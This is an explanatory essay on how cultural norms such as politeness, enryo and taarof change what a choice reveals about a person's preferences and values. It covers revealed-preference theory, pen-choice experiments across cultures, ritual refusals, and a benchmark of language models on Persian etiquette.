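# How Culture Changes What the Same Choice Reveals About Values

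## What a choice can reveal, and what must be assumed to read it

Economists, psychologists and engineers who train AI systems all infer what people want from what they choose. To do this, they have to make assumptions about how wants lead to choices, and those assumptions may fit one culture better than another. Where the assumptions fit badly, an observer can record every choice correctly and still be wrong about what people want.

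A man who joins a riot against his government may not want it to fall. *Private and Public Preferences* points out that he may only think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. His act shows only that he would rather riot than not, which is a truism. So what can an observer infer from a choice about the wants behind it? What else does the observer have to know, and how much of that knowledge is particular to a culture?

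### Choice, preference and value

A choice is the visible act of selecting one option among several. Refusing and deciding to wait also count as choices. A preference is how much a person likes or wants an option, whether or not she picks it, and nobody can observe it directly. The psychologists Savani, Markus and Conner point out in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?* that researchers often use the two words interchangeably.

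A value is a lasting standard a person cares about, such as honesty, fairness or respect for others, and it shapes many preferences. A woman who cares about honesty may prefer a blunt doctor to a soothing one, and a newspaper that prints its corrections to one that buries them. To learn her values from her choices, an observer has to infer her preferences first and then infer her values from those, so a mistake about her preferences carries over into the conclusions about her values.

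### Revealed preference

Economists once explained decisions by the pleasure people expected from them. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should make do with rankings, which show that a person prefers bread to rice but not by how much. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice, with no mention of mental states. Most economists did not go that far, and Samuelson may later have changed his mind. But they kept revealed preference, the method that grew out of his proposal, in which they infer what people prefer from what they choose.

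The method requires choices to be consistent. If Ana takes coffee and turns down tea one day, she should not take tea and turn down coffee on another day when both are on offer. Economists call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. A less strict condition, named after Herman Chernoff, applies when options are removed. If Ana takes coffee from a counter with coffee, tea and juice, she should still take coffee when the juice runs out. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, set out a series of such conditions in order of strictness. A person whose choices meet the strictest one chooses as if from a single ranking of all the options.

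That ranking describes what Ana picks. To infer what she likes, an observer needs a choice model, an assumption about how preferences, beliefs, norms, habits and constraints produce a choice. The simplest model is that people know their options and take the one they like best. It is so natural that observers often use it without noticing.

Inferring a preference from a choice can also easily go wrong. Suppose Ana orders lentil soup at a work lunch, and a colleague concludes that she likes it better than the fish. She may wrongly believe that the fish is stale. Her manager may be paying, and the fish may cost twice as much, so ordering it would make her look greedy. That is a norm cost, which is what a person loses when her choice breaks a social rule. She may have ordered soup every Tuesday for six years and no longer read the menu. She may be allergic to fish. Or the waiter may have told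 her that the fish was finished, so she had fewer options than her colleague thinks. In none of these cases does her order show that she likes soup more than fish, and her colleague can't tell them apart just by seeing what she orders.

This doesn't trouble some economists, because they aren't trying to describe anyone's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat a preference as only a summary of a pattern of choices. If Ana reliably orders soup when her manager pays, then she "prefers" soup in that situation, and a caterer stocking the kitchen needs to know nothing more. This definition is much less useful to a friend who wants to cook Ana a dinner she will enjoy, or to anyone who wants to predict her order when she pays for herself, because they need to know why she ordered the soup.

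### The polite guest

The economist Amartya Sen was an early critic of Samuelson's programme in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he criticized the consistency conditions themselves and called the idea behind them "essentially confused", basing his argument on an example about an apple.

A guest at a dinner table can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing. She would like the apple, but she behaves decently and takes nothing. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. Write *x* for taking nothing, *y* for the apple and *z* for the second apple, and write C for what she chooses from a set of options. Her choices are then:

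C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}

When the basket holds one apple, she seems to prefer taking nothing to taking the apple, and when it holds two, she seems to prefer the reverse. These choices violate both the weak axiom and Chernoff's milder condition. Yet her behavior isn't odd, because she wants an apple but doesn't want to take the last one. An observer who knows the etiquette can see that she has a steady preference and follows a steady rule, while one who doesn't know it will think she can't make up her mind.

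Dietrich and List give a similar example of a guest who wants as much cake as he can have without looking greedy, so he never takes the largest slice and takes the second largest instead. He chooses the 80-gram slice when offered 100, 80 and 60 grams, but the 60-gram slice when offered only 80 and 60. These choices violate the weak axiom because he picks 80 grams over 60 in the first case and 60 over 80 in the second, even though his aim is the same in both.

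In Sen's second kind of case, the extra option changes what the chooser believes. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have declined if the acquaintance had offered tea or cocaine, because they would have learned something about the host. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made a similar point in 1957 with a diner who orders fish when the menu lists only fish and steak. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also serves snails and frog's legs, and the diner switches to steak. He wanted steak all along, but only from a good restaurant, and in his experience only good restaurants serve snails.

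Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish these cases from that of the apple. The diner uses the menu as a clue to the steak's quality, which doesn't itself depend on what else is on the menu. But whether an apple is the last one does depend on what else is in the basket, so nobody can state the guest's rule without mentioning the basket's other contents. To understand the two choices, an observer has to find out what the diner believes and what rule the guest follows.

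In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen suggested that such a person might first limit herself to the options she regards as permissible, then pick the best of those. He also described a government that bans every newspaper except its own. A reader who might well have bought the government's newspaper when others were on sale now refuses to buy it as a protest, so his refusal reveals little about how much he likes it.

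Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether people's choices are consistent without considering something external to those choices, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

### Redescribing the apple

Defenders of the standard theory reply that the guest never faced the same option twice. In one case she could take the last apple, and in the other she could take an apple and leave one. She can therefore rank the first option below taking nothing and the second above it without contradiction.

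The reply works, but it weakens the theory considerably. If an observer may rename an option whenever the other options change, then no option appears in two different sets, and no pattern of choices could violate the weak axiom. The observer also loses evidence, because what the guest does with a last apple no longer bears on what she would do with any other apple.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues try to limit the renaming. They count taking an apple from one basket or another as the same act unless the baskets differ in some feature that matters to the chooser's criterion. This saves the consistency conditions, but somebody has to specify which features matter, and the choices do not settle that. They accept this, writing that their repair does not "in any way detract" from Sen's basic argument.

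The repair requires an observer to know which rules of etiquette the guest follows, not only that she is polite. Scholars who retell the apple story disagree on those rules. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, the guest may take the only apple if there is an orange beside it, since she is no longer taking the last piece of fruit. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' version, a polite person does not take a fruit that is the only one of its kind, so the orange makes no difference. They also imagine a custom under which diners defer to their elders over mangoes but no other fruit.

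Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, instead include the norm in the theory. They represent it as a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a set of options and one option that a person may not choose from that set. A chooser is rational if she picks the best of the options that remain. When the list is empty, this is the ordinary theory.

Under the old method, a guest who takes nothing reveals that she likes taking nothing at least as much as taking the apple. Under the new method, her refusal is not evidence about her taste for apples, which is surely right, because the apple was never open to her. Her choice from the two-apple basket is still evidence, because she was free to take an apple or leave it, and she took one.

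Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restriction on where the list of forbidden pairs comes from. This makes the theory general, but it also lets an observer explain any behaviour by declaring everything forbidden except what the person took. The list is useful only if the observer has independent evidence for it, for instance from asking people or watching what they do when nobody else wants the apple. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, let an option have properties that depend on its setting, such as whether taking it would respect a local norm, but the observer still needs some way to learn the norm.

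### The logistic choice rule

Real people waver, and a theory in which one odd choice counts as a contradiction is hard to use on them. Researchers therefore often work with probabilities. Let u(A) be a number for how strongly a person is drawn to option A, and u(B) the same for B. The logistic choice rule gives the probability that she picks A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

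The probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between the two numbers. It is one half when they are equal and approaches one as A's number rises further above the other.

Suppose the polite guest values an apple at 2 units more than nothing, and breaking the norm against taking the last one subtracts 3. The net difference is −1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(1)), or about 27%, that she takes the last apple. An observer who sees many such dinners but doesn't know the norm will run the formula backwards, get −1, and conclude that she mildly dislikes apples.

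He has no way to catch the mistake from last apples alone, because quite different guests produce the same 27%. They come apart when the host holds out one apple while another stays in the basket, so that the norm cost disappears:

| Liking for an apple over nothing | Norm cost of taking the last one | Takes the last apple | Takes an apple when another remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27% | 88% |
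| 0 | 1 | 27% | 50% |
| −1 | 0 | 27% | 27% |

The observer needed data from a different situation, because more data of the same kind would not have helped. He also had to know enough about manners to think of that situation.

Preference models, which are trained on human comparisons of AI answers to predict which answer people will prefer, commonly use the same rule. The two numbers are then scores for the two answers, and training adjusts the scores so that the rule gives the answers people picked the higher probability. The rule is also the two-option case of a formula common in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that infer what an agent wants from what it does. Skalse and Abate (2023) regard that formula and its usual alternatives as far too simple for human behaviour in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

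### Misreadings and real differences

The observer wrongly inferred that the guest dislikes apples because his choice model did not fit her. Observers can misread values in the same way. A guest in another house might eat the last apple because, where she grew up, leaving food behind insults the cook. She and the first guest act in opposite ways, but both act out of respect for others at the table, so an observer who sees respect in only one of them has misread the other.

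People also differ in what they value. Two guests may have learned the same table manners and like apples equally, yet one takes the last apple because he doesn't much care whether anybody else gets one. An observer who sees a difference in values here is right. Values and norms are not fully separate, since a person who cares more about others will usually mind breaking a norm more. But an observer can roughly tell the cases apart by changing the circumstances so that custom, beliefs and budgets no longer lead the two people to different choices. If they still choose differently, a difference in values becomes the likelier explanation. An observer who skips this step can also make the opposite mistake and attribute every unfamiliar choice to courtesy, when some of the people he watches have different values from his.

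"Culture" here means shared practices and ideas about how to behave, not nationality as such. Savani and colleagues use "Indians" and "North Americans" to mean people taking part in particular settings. They note that the same person may move between several settings, and that class, religion, language and generation shape people along with country. Their volunteers were students at colleges in Mumbai and northern California. The Indian students were less likely to choose what they liked best, and the researchers extend that result only to people in similar settings making everyday purchases.

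## Choosing a pen: taste, caution or good manners

A researcher at San Francisco airport asked waiting travellers to fill in a short questionnaire, then let each of them choose one of five pens as thanks. According to *Self and Culture*, a psychology textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, all the pens wrote in black, but three or four had one outer colour and the rest had another. Kim and Markus (1999), in *Deviance or uniqueness, harmony or conformity?*, found that 74% of the European Americans took a pen in the less common colour, compared with 24% of the East Asians.

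Kim and Markus took the travellers' choice of pen as a sign of what they liked, and what they liked as a sign of what they valued. They argued that Americans associate uniqueness with freedom and independence, while East Asians associate conformity with connectedness and harmony, so each group had come to like what its culture praises. Two of their other three studies used abstract figures, and East Asians again preferred the ones that stood for conformity. That preference is harder to explain by good manners, because liking an unusual figure doesn't take it away from anyone else.

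The evidence from the pens is weaker than the percentages suggest, partly because only 56 travellers took part. A traveller who took the nearest pen regardless of colour would get the uncommon colour 20% of the time if one of the five pens had it, and 40% if two did. The Americans' 74% is far above both rates, but the East Asians' 24% lies between them, so the East Asians may not have been seeking the common colour at all.

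### Who chooses next

Someone who takes the only green pen leaves no green pen for the next person, much as Sen's dinner guest would by taking the last apple. Yamagishi, Hashimoto and Schug (2008), in *Preferences Versus Strategies as Explanations for Culture-Specific Behavior*, suspected that East Asians liked the unusual pen as much as anyone but left it so as not to offend. They asked 55 students at Hokkaido University in Japan and 50 at the University of Michigan to imagine choosing from four pens of one colour and one of another. Each student answered for several situations, and these are the shares who said they would take the odd one out:

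| Imagined situation | Japanese students | American students |
|---|---|---|
| A thank-you gift, with no further details | 53% | 70% |
| The same gift, choosing first of five people | 45% | 47% |
| The same gift, choosing last of five people | 71% | 72% |

The students also imagined buying a pen in a shop, and both groups answered almost exactly as they had for choosing last.

The two groups differed only when they didn't know whether anyone else would mind. When given no details, the Japanese students answered much as they did when four people were waiting behind them, and the Americans much as they did when nobody was. Yamagishi and his colleagues call this a default strategy, meaning what a person does when the situation is unclear. A person in doubt can mistakenly give up a pen that nobody else wanted, or take one that somebody did want and get a bad reputation. The second mistake is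 more serious where groups are closed to outsiders and a lost friend or colleague is hard to replace. Yamagishi and his colleagues argue that Japan is more like this than the United States, so the Japanese hold back unless they can see that it is unnecessary. On this reading, the two groups have similar preferences but make different assumptions about whether taking the pen would bring disapproval.

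The 17-point gap in the first situation was barely statistically significant. With about 50 students in each group, the near-equal results of 71% and 72% are also compatible with a true difference of up to about 17 points in either direction, so the study could have missed a modest difference in taste. The students had also seen all the situations in the same order, and may have guessed from the contrast what the researchers had in mind. To check this, the researchers gave another 53 Japanese students only one situation each. About 38% of those choosing first took the unusual pen, compared with 63% of those choosing last.

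They then watched 654 Japanese students choose real pens, some from a cup in the experimenter's hand and others from a cup in a private booth. The students chose the unusual colour more often in private, and less often when they had just played a game in which other players monitored them. Both effects were small. The gap between countries was larger. When an experimenter held the cup, 63% of 30 Stanford students took the unusual pen, compared with 35% of 126 Japanese students.

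If fear of being seen were the whole explanation, privacy should have closed more of that gap. Yamagishi and his colleagues can reply that people follow a default without thinking, so they may follow it even in an empty booth. But a habit that people follow unthinkingly in private looks much like a taste. If a person can plainly see that nobody is left to choose, a habit of holding back should stop, but a taste for common colours should remain.

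Hashimoto, Li and Yamagishi set up that situation with real pens in *Beliefs and preferences in cultural agents and cultural game players* (2011). Two Japanese students sat at opposite ends of a row, and three of the researchers' assistants sat between them, posing as participants. The first student took a pen from a cup with four of one colour and one of another, then passed the cup on. The assistants emptied it, one of them secretly taking two. The experimenter then gave the last student a fresh cup with the same mix, so that the student wouldn't think the single odd pen was the colour everyone else had left or the one they had all wanted.

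Of the 30 students who chose first, 28 took a common pen. Of the 31 who chose last, only 16 did, although a random pick would have given about 25. So these students seem to have preferred the unusual colour when nobody was left to choose after them. However, Hashimoto and colleagues tested no Americans, who may still have a stronger preference for the unusual pen than these students, 48% of whom took it when choosing last.

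The Japanese word *enryo* describes this kind of restraint, giving up something you want so as not to seem pushy. To see who practises it, Hashimoto and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 106 residents of Sapporo chose a pen and then filled in questionnaires. Those who had taken a common colour were warier of other people and more inclined to agree with statements such as "I have often felt that strangers were looking at me critically". They were no more likely to see themselves as bound up with others, which counts against the idea that they took the common pen because they valued fitting in.

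The same group of researchers had found a similar pattern with modesty. When they simply asked Japanese participants how they had done on a supposed intelligence test, more than two thirds said below average, but when they offered a bonus for judging their performance correctly, more than two thirds said above average.

### A larger replication

Otterbring, Bhatnagar and Folwarczny (2022), in *Selecting the special or choosing the common?*, repeated the pen question online with 729 people, 499 born in the United States and 230 in China. Participants imagined four orange pens and one green one and said which they would take. Of the Americans, 62.5% chose green, compared with 50% of the Chinese. The correlation between country and choice was .12, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, while in the airport study it had been .52.

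The much larger sample therefore shows a small difference in the original direction. Only 24% of the East Asians at the airport had taken the unusual colour, and Otterbring and colleagues suggest that global media and economic growth have since made Chinese people more individualistic. They also mention more ordinary explanations, such as that their participants read about pens instead of seeing them and that the Chinese participants answered in English. Replications also tend to find smaller effects than the studies they repeat.

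Comparing 50% to 24% is also a problem because careless choices would have produced different results in the two settings. At the airport, a careless traveller would have taken a common pen most of the time, because there were more of them. Online, participants chose between the words "green" and "orange", so a careless one would have picked green half the time. The Chinese result was also half, so it could reflect a change in values over twenty years, or people who didn't much care which word they clicked.

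The replication also can't show whether the original difference came from taste or caution, because both explanations predict that more Americans than Chinese will take the green pen when given no further details. A small gap fits the caution explanation reasonably well, since choosing an imaginary pen on a website deprives nobody, but the gap would also be small if the cultures differed only slightly in taste. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to vary who chose next, as the Japanese experiments did.

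### Leaving the other person a choice

A third group of researchers gives people credit for taking the common item. The University of Amsterdam's *Everyday acts of cooperation around the world* (2021) gives the example of a participant who picks from two blue pens and a green one, knowing that another person will choose from what remains. If she takes a blue pen, the other person can still choose either colour, but if she takes the green one, only blue is left. The researchers count taking a blue pen as social mindfulness, a kindness that requires little sacrifice.

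They describe the airport study's conformist as considerate, but she may be neither. Someone who takes the blue pen out of caution, because she fears what a stranger will think of her, gets the same score as someone who takes it out of consideration, so that the stranger can have what he likes. The participant makes many such choices, but as with the last apple, more choices of the same kind don't reveal her reason.

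Van Doesum and colleagues (2021), in *Social mindfulness and prosociality vary across the globe*, gave the task to 8,354 people in 31 industrialized countries and regions. ScienceAlert's *Are people in your culture are mindful of others* lists Japan among the highest scorers, but South Korea and Hong Kong among the lowest, along with the United States, Canada and India. Austria and Mexico were near the top. East Asian countries should all have scored high if taking the common item reflected a general East Asian attachment to harmony. An observer therefore can't use a division between East and West to work out what the task measures.

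### Asking people what they like first

All these researchers inferred what people liked from what they took. Savani and colleagues instead asked people what they liked before they chose, to see how often their choices matched their preferences.

They expected the answer to depend on a culture's model of agency, its shared idea of how a good person acts. In what they call the disjoint model, common in North America, a person acts well by following her own preferences and goals. In the conjoint model, which they expected to find in India, she acts well by responding to her obligations and other people's expectations, which can mean holding back her own preferences.

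In their third study, 30 American and 30 Indian students rated pictures of 64 everyday items, including cups, shirts and umbrellas. They then saw the items again in groups of four similar ones and said which they would choose for themselves. The Americans picked an item they had rated highest 73% of the time, compared with 63% for the Indians.

The fourth study used real pens because participants in the earlier studies had not received the cups or umbrellas they were asked about. Forty-nine American and 60 Indian students tried five black gel pens and answered six questions about each, on things such as its look, its ink and how it wrote. They then chose one to take home. Of the Americans, 84% took the pen they had rated highest, compared with 62% of the Indians.

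More random error in the Indian students' ratings could have produced the gap by itself, but several checks make this explanation unlikely. The six answers about each pen agreed with one another equally well in both groups, and the Indian students' ratings varied more from pen to pen, so these students did have preferences. In an earlier study, students in both countries also rated things at similar speeds and gave the same rating about equally often when asked again. The checks can't rule out a consistent bias, because a student who praised a pen to please the experimenter might have praised it on all six questions.

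Another possibility was that the Indian students thought ten minutes' work didn't entitle them to the best pen, so out of modesty they avoided whichever looked most expensive. The researchers asked 102 more Indian students to rate each pen and estimate its price. In this group, 67% took their favourite. How much a student liked a pen predicted whether she took it, but her estimate of its price did not.

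The researchers suspected that the choices had not been social enough, so they tried several versions involving other people. In one, a friend watched the student rate and choose. In another, the student chose a pen for a friend sitting beside her. None of these changed how often Indian students chose what they had rated highest. A separate study found that an item's apparent practicality influenced Indian choices more than American ones. For example, a student may love the look of one pen but take another because she thinks it will last through her exams. This would explain some of the gap without involving courtesy.

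The experimenters also took choice away. In one study they let students pick a pen, then apologised, said it was the last of its kind and gave them a different one. In another they chose the pen for the student. The Americans liked a pen less when they had not chosen it, while the Indians liked it about equally either way. These Americans evidently valued choosing as well as the pen itself. Indians may not even think of picking a pen as a choice. *What Counts as a Choice?* reports five studies in which Americans were more likely than Indians to describe actions as choices, whether trivial or important.

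Savani and colleagues chose students from prestigious Mumbai colleges because their lives resembled those of the Californian students. The Mumbai students came from middle- and upper-class families and watched MTV and Hollywood films. The gap may therefore be wider between people who have less in common, but the groups were small. The gap may also be wider for some larger decisions. In an older survey that the researchers cite, only 5% of Americans said they would marry someone who met all their requirements but whom they didn't love, compared with about half of Indians.

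### When people are reminded of a norm

In *When Norms Loom Larger Than the Self*, published seven years later, Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues (2015) examined whether social norms were the reason. They first asked 188 people online how others in their society would regard Rita, a young professional. Some read that she chose clothes, food and music only by what she liked. Others read that she also considered what was practical and how her choices would look. In both countries, participants expected others to approve more of the second Rita.

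The researchers concluded that Indians and Americans face the same norm against choosing only by one's own preferences, but the small difference they found is weak evidence for this. People expected approval for both versions of Rita, with average ratings of 5.5 and 6.0 on a seven-point scale, and the second Rita may just have sounded more sensible.

In three more experiments, the researchers had people rate items, then brought norms to mind before or during the choices. Students in California and Bangalore said after each choice whether it had been easy or difficult. For half the students, the screen showed a pair of smiling eyes under "easy" and frowning eyes under "difficult", to suggest that somebody was watching. In the next experiment, people online took a supposed typing test, in which they copied out a paragraph claiming that their compatriots either approved or disapproved of people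 who followed their own preferences. In the last, the researchers told people that their values were either very different from their compatriots' or very similar. Earlier work had suggested that people try to fit in when they hear they are unusual and try to stand out when they hear they are typical.

| What the researchers varied | Indians chose a top-rated item | Americans chose a top-rated item |
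|---|---|---|
| No eyes / drawn eyes | 75% / 68% | 83% / 87% |
| Norm for / against following one's own preferences | 71% / 65% | 75% / 75% |
| Told they are typical / unusual | 72% / 65% | 76% / 74% |

The Indians' choices changed each time, while any differences in the Americans' choices were small enough to be chance. Savani and colleagues infer that Indians are more strongly motivated to follow norms, even when the norms are the same in both countries. The typing and values experiments are better evidence than the drawn-eyes experiment because they had 506 and 775 participants. The drawn eyes were tested on only 112 students, and the change among the Indians was barely significant. It is also odd that drawn eyes had an effect when a real friend had not, possibly because the friend had also watched the ratings and may have influenced both the ratings and the choices.

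The shifts were only six or seven percentage points, and participants who had just copied out a paragraph about what their country approves of may have guessed what the experimenter was after. The researchers cite other experiments in which Americans responded strongly to norms, and suggest that the Americans in this one wanted to stay consistent with ratings they had just given. If so, they may have been following a norm too, since praising one pen and taking another looks odd where people think a good person acts on her own preferences.

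### How much one pen reveals

An observer can use the 2008 figures to work out how strongly someone's choice of a pen suggests that she had rated it highest. Suppose she takes pen A, and he wants to compare the possibility that A was her favourite with the possibility that B was. He needs to know how likely she was to take A in each case.

For an American student, the probability of taking her favourite is 0.84. If B was her favourite, there is a 0.16 chance that she took some other pen. Spread evenly over the four others, that gives A a chance of 0.04. For an Indian student the corresponding figures are 0.62 and 0.38/4, or 0.095. The ratios are:

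American: 0.84 / 0.04 = 21

Indian: 0.62 / 0.095 ≈ 6.5

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. The American's choice favours A over B by 21 to 1, and the Indian's by about 6.5 to 1. Both are good evidence, but an observer who used the American figure for everyone would be too confident about the Indian students.

That can change his conclusion. Suppose other things she had told him already suggested that B was ten times as likely as A to be her favourite. If she is American, seeing her take A should change his mind, because 21 outweighs 10, making A about twice as likely as B. If she is Indian, he should still favour B, by about three to two.

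With so few students, the American ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 40 and the Indian one from about 4 to 11. The students' other choices were also, on average, closer to the top of their own rankings than an even spread would give. A choice is therefore weaker evidence against a close second favourite than the ratio suggests, and stronger evidence against a pen the student disliked.

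Watching the same person again may help. If an Indian student takes pen A on two days, and anything that might lead her away from her favourite is independent from one day to the next, the observer can multiply the ratios and get about 43 to 1. But if she leaves her favourite in the cup because she thinks it too flashy for college, she will leave it there the next day too, and the second choice will add almost no evidence about which pen she prefers.

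## Declining an offer out of courtesy

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may wave away the fare and say "Be my guest this time." A foreign passenger might thank him and get out, but an Iranian passenger would say she couldn't possibly accept and insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) uses this exchange to illustrate taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people often do not mean their offers, refusals and insistence literally.

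The driver's refusal is a ritual. Courtesy requires him to turn down the money, and both he and the passenger expect her to offer it again. She does, he may refuse once more, she insists, and he takes it. Persian speakers have stock phrases for such moments. *How Ta’ārof works* (Ghaderi, 2025) lists one, *qābeli nadāre*, which literally means "it is not worthy" and plays down the value of a gift or service. The foreigner understood every word the driver said but took the refusal literally, thanked him and left without paying.

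An observer who took these choices at face value would wrongly conclude that the driver would rather give the ride away than be paid, and that the passenger would rather pay than ride free. Researchers could argue about whether manners played any part in the pen studies because no explicit rule told a traveller which colour to take, whereas here both people know the rule and each counts on the other to know it.

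Accepting can also be a courtesy. In another of Sadr and colleagues' scenes, a guest who is full has refused chocolate several times, and the host says he won't take no for an answer. The guest should now take a piece out of respect, even if he doesn't plan to eat it. A non-Iranian volunteer who read this scene refused again, replying, "Excuse me? I said no!"

### A Chinese dinner invitation

Suppose a visitor in China gets up to leave and her host says, "Please stay for dinner." According to CARLA's *Chinese Refusals*, a guide for language teachers from the University of Minnesota, this is often just a way of saying goodbye, and she shouldn't accept right away. She declines, saying it would be too much trouble for him.

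His reply shows whether he meant the invitation. If he was only being polite, he says "Then next time" and she goes home. If he was sincere, he says that it is no trouble and they are only having something simple, then asks again. She declines again and he presses harder. At about the third invitation she accepts, perhaps on condition that he doesn't cook anything special.

The guest's first refusal lets her find out whether the host's dinner invitation is sincere without either of them having to ask. If she had accepted immediately, a host who was only being polite would have had to feed her. She risks very little by declining, because a host who wants her to stay will ask again. But this works only if he knows the custom, since a host who takes her first refusal as final will send her home hungry when she wanted to stay.

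### Telling a courteous no from a real one

The first refusal reveals almost nothing about appetite, since a hungry guest and a full one both make it. Later rounds reveal more. CARLA's guide describes a ritual invitation as growing weaker with each repetition and a sincere one as growing stronger. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) similarly describes a Persian guest who refuses food twice and accepts it the third time. Still, a host can't rely on the number of refusals alone, because the guest who refused the chocolate several times really was full.

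The reasons people give can also help show whether they mean a refusal. In *Yes or no* (2020), 22 native Mandarin speakers role-played 12 everyday scenes in which a professor or friend invited them somewhere or offered them something. Their ritual refusals tended to be immediate and brief, with a vague reason or a remark about the trouble to the host. When they really meant no, they hesitated, softened the refusal and named a specific outside obstacle. This makes sense because a host can reply that it's no trouble, but can't move an exam scheduled for the next morning.

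The way someone makes an offer can also show whether they mean it. CARLA's *Invitations* points out that a sincere invitation usually names a time and a place and asks for an answer. English speakers rely on these cues too, and few people would take "we must have lunch sometime" as a real invitation.

Relationship and setting can reverse what courtesy requires. In one of Sadr and colleagues' scenes, a boss in an Iranian office gets up to pour himself coffee and asks an employee whether she would like some. She should decline at first. In another, an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting and offers it to the CEO, who should accept because declining would seem disrespectful. A speaker can also openly drop the ritual and ask for a straight answer.

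Even Iranians cannot rely on a fixed list of signs to tell a ritual refusal from a real one. In *Refusals of invitations and offers in Persian*, Babai Shishavan (2016) observed Iranians refusing sincere offers and checked the refusals against features that the psychologists Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark had proposed for insincere invitations, such as the speaker pretending and the listener recognising the pretence and playing along. The ritual refusals had these features, but the features did not always distinguish them from real ones. In group interviews, Iranians explained that they refused ritually to be polite and to protect both people's standing.

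### Politeness as protecting face

*Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987), by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, presents the best-known general theory of such behaviour. They divide "face", a person's public self-image, into two wants. Positive face is the want for other people's approval, and negative face is the want to be left free to act. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. A request limits the listener's freedom, and a refusal can suggest that the speaker doesn't value what the listener offered.

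In their account, a speaker estimates how serious the threat is by adding three things:

W = D + P + R

The threat an act poses grows with the social distance between the two people, the listener's power over the speaker, and how great an imposition their culture considers the act to be. The greater the threat, the more indirectly a tactful person will speak, and when it is very great she may say nothing at all. Either answer from the dinner guest poses a threat, since accepting imposes on her host and declining may slight him. She solves this by declining for his sake.

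In China, pressing a guest three times is a sign of warmth, and a host who gave up after the first refusal might seem not to have meant the invitation. This is harder to explain if people want to be left free to act, because pressing three times should then be ruder than asking once. Gu Yueguo made this objection in *Politeness phenomena in modern Chinese* (1990). He argued that Chinese speakers do not ordinarily regard an insistent invitation as a threat to the guest's freedom, and that politeness is a set of rules society enforces more than a tool individuals use for their own ends. LuMing Mao added in *Beyond politeness theory* (1994) that Chinese face depends on the community's recognition, whereas Brown and Levinson base face on the individual's own wants. Ghaderi reaches a similar conclusion about taarof, in which people build up each other's standing as well as avoid damaging it.

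Brown and Levinson's defenders can answer that R, the formula's measure of imposition, already varies by culture and may be close to zero for a repeated invitation in China. That would explain why insisting does no harm, but not why a host ought to insist. The Mandarin role-plays don't settle the matter, because although ritual refusal depended partly on who had more power, as the formula predicts, a shared rule that applies differently to professors and friends could also produce that pattern.

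The dispute affects what an observer can learn from a refusal. If the guest is choosing a strategy, her refusal is evidence of how much she worries about imposing on this particular host, but if she is following a rule that everyone follows, it is evidence only that she knows the rule. An observer could try to tell which by watching her when accepting would cause no trouble, such as when the tea is already poured. If she still declines the first offer, she is probably following a rule.

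### How Japanese and American speakers refuse

People also phrase sincere refusals differently across cultures, so the wording is a less reliable clue. *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English* (Takahashi and Beebe, 1987) describes a meeting at which President Nixon asked Prime Minister Satō to limit Japan's textile exports. Satō replied *zensho shimasu*, which the interpreter translated literally as "I'll take care of it." Japanese politicians use the phrase as a polite refusal, but Nixon took it as a promise and was furious when Japan did nothing.

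Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz compared refusals more systematically in *Pragmatic transfer in ESL refusals* (1990). They divided each refusal into parts, such as an apology, an excuse or a kind word about the offer, and compared which parts people used and in what order. Americans typically began with something positive, such as "I would like to", then apologised and gave an excuse. When Japanese speakers refused an equal, they usually began with the apology and went straight to the excuse. They apologised more often than Americans to people of higher status and less often to people of lower status, and their excuses were often much less specific than the Americans'. Japanese speakers kept many of these habits when they spoke English.

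Takahashi and Beebe gave 80 people 12 written situations, each with a gap that only a refusal would fit. In one, a cleaning woman has broken a vase and offers to pay for it. Americans typically told her once not to worry, while Japanese speakers told her not to worry, added a reflection such as "Things with shapes eventually break", and told her again. Because the answers were written, they show what people think they would say, which may be tidier than what they say in conversation.

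A vague excuse can mean different things in different cultures. In the Mandarin role-plays, it suggested that the speaker might still accept, but the Japanese speakers gave vaguer excuses than Americans when the situation called for a real refusal. A host who learned to read refusals in Beijing and then moved to Tokyo might keep pressing people who had already said no.

### Testing language models on taarof

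Sadr and colleagues built TaarofBench to test how language models handle taarof. It has 450 short scenes, each with a place, two roles, some background and an opening remark, to which the model must reply in character. In about 70% of the scenes Persian etiquette calls for taarof, and in the rest taarof would be out of place. The researchers wrote 150 of the scenes, basing the expected behaviour on 15 academic and cultural sources. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote two variations on each, and five native speakers reviewed them all. GPT-4 also gave a yes-or-no judgement of whether each reply fitted, based on the scene and a description of the expected behaviour.

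The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenes to 33 people in three groups of 11. One group was heritage speakers, people with a family background in Persian.

| Who replied | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
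| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

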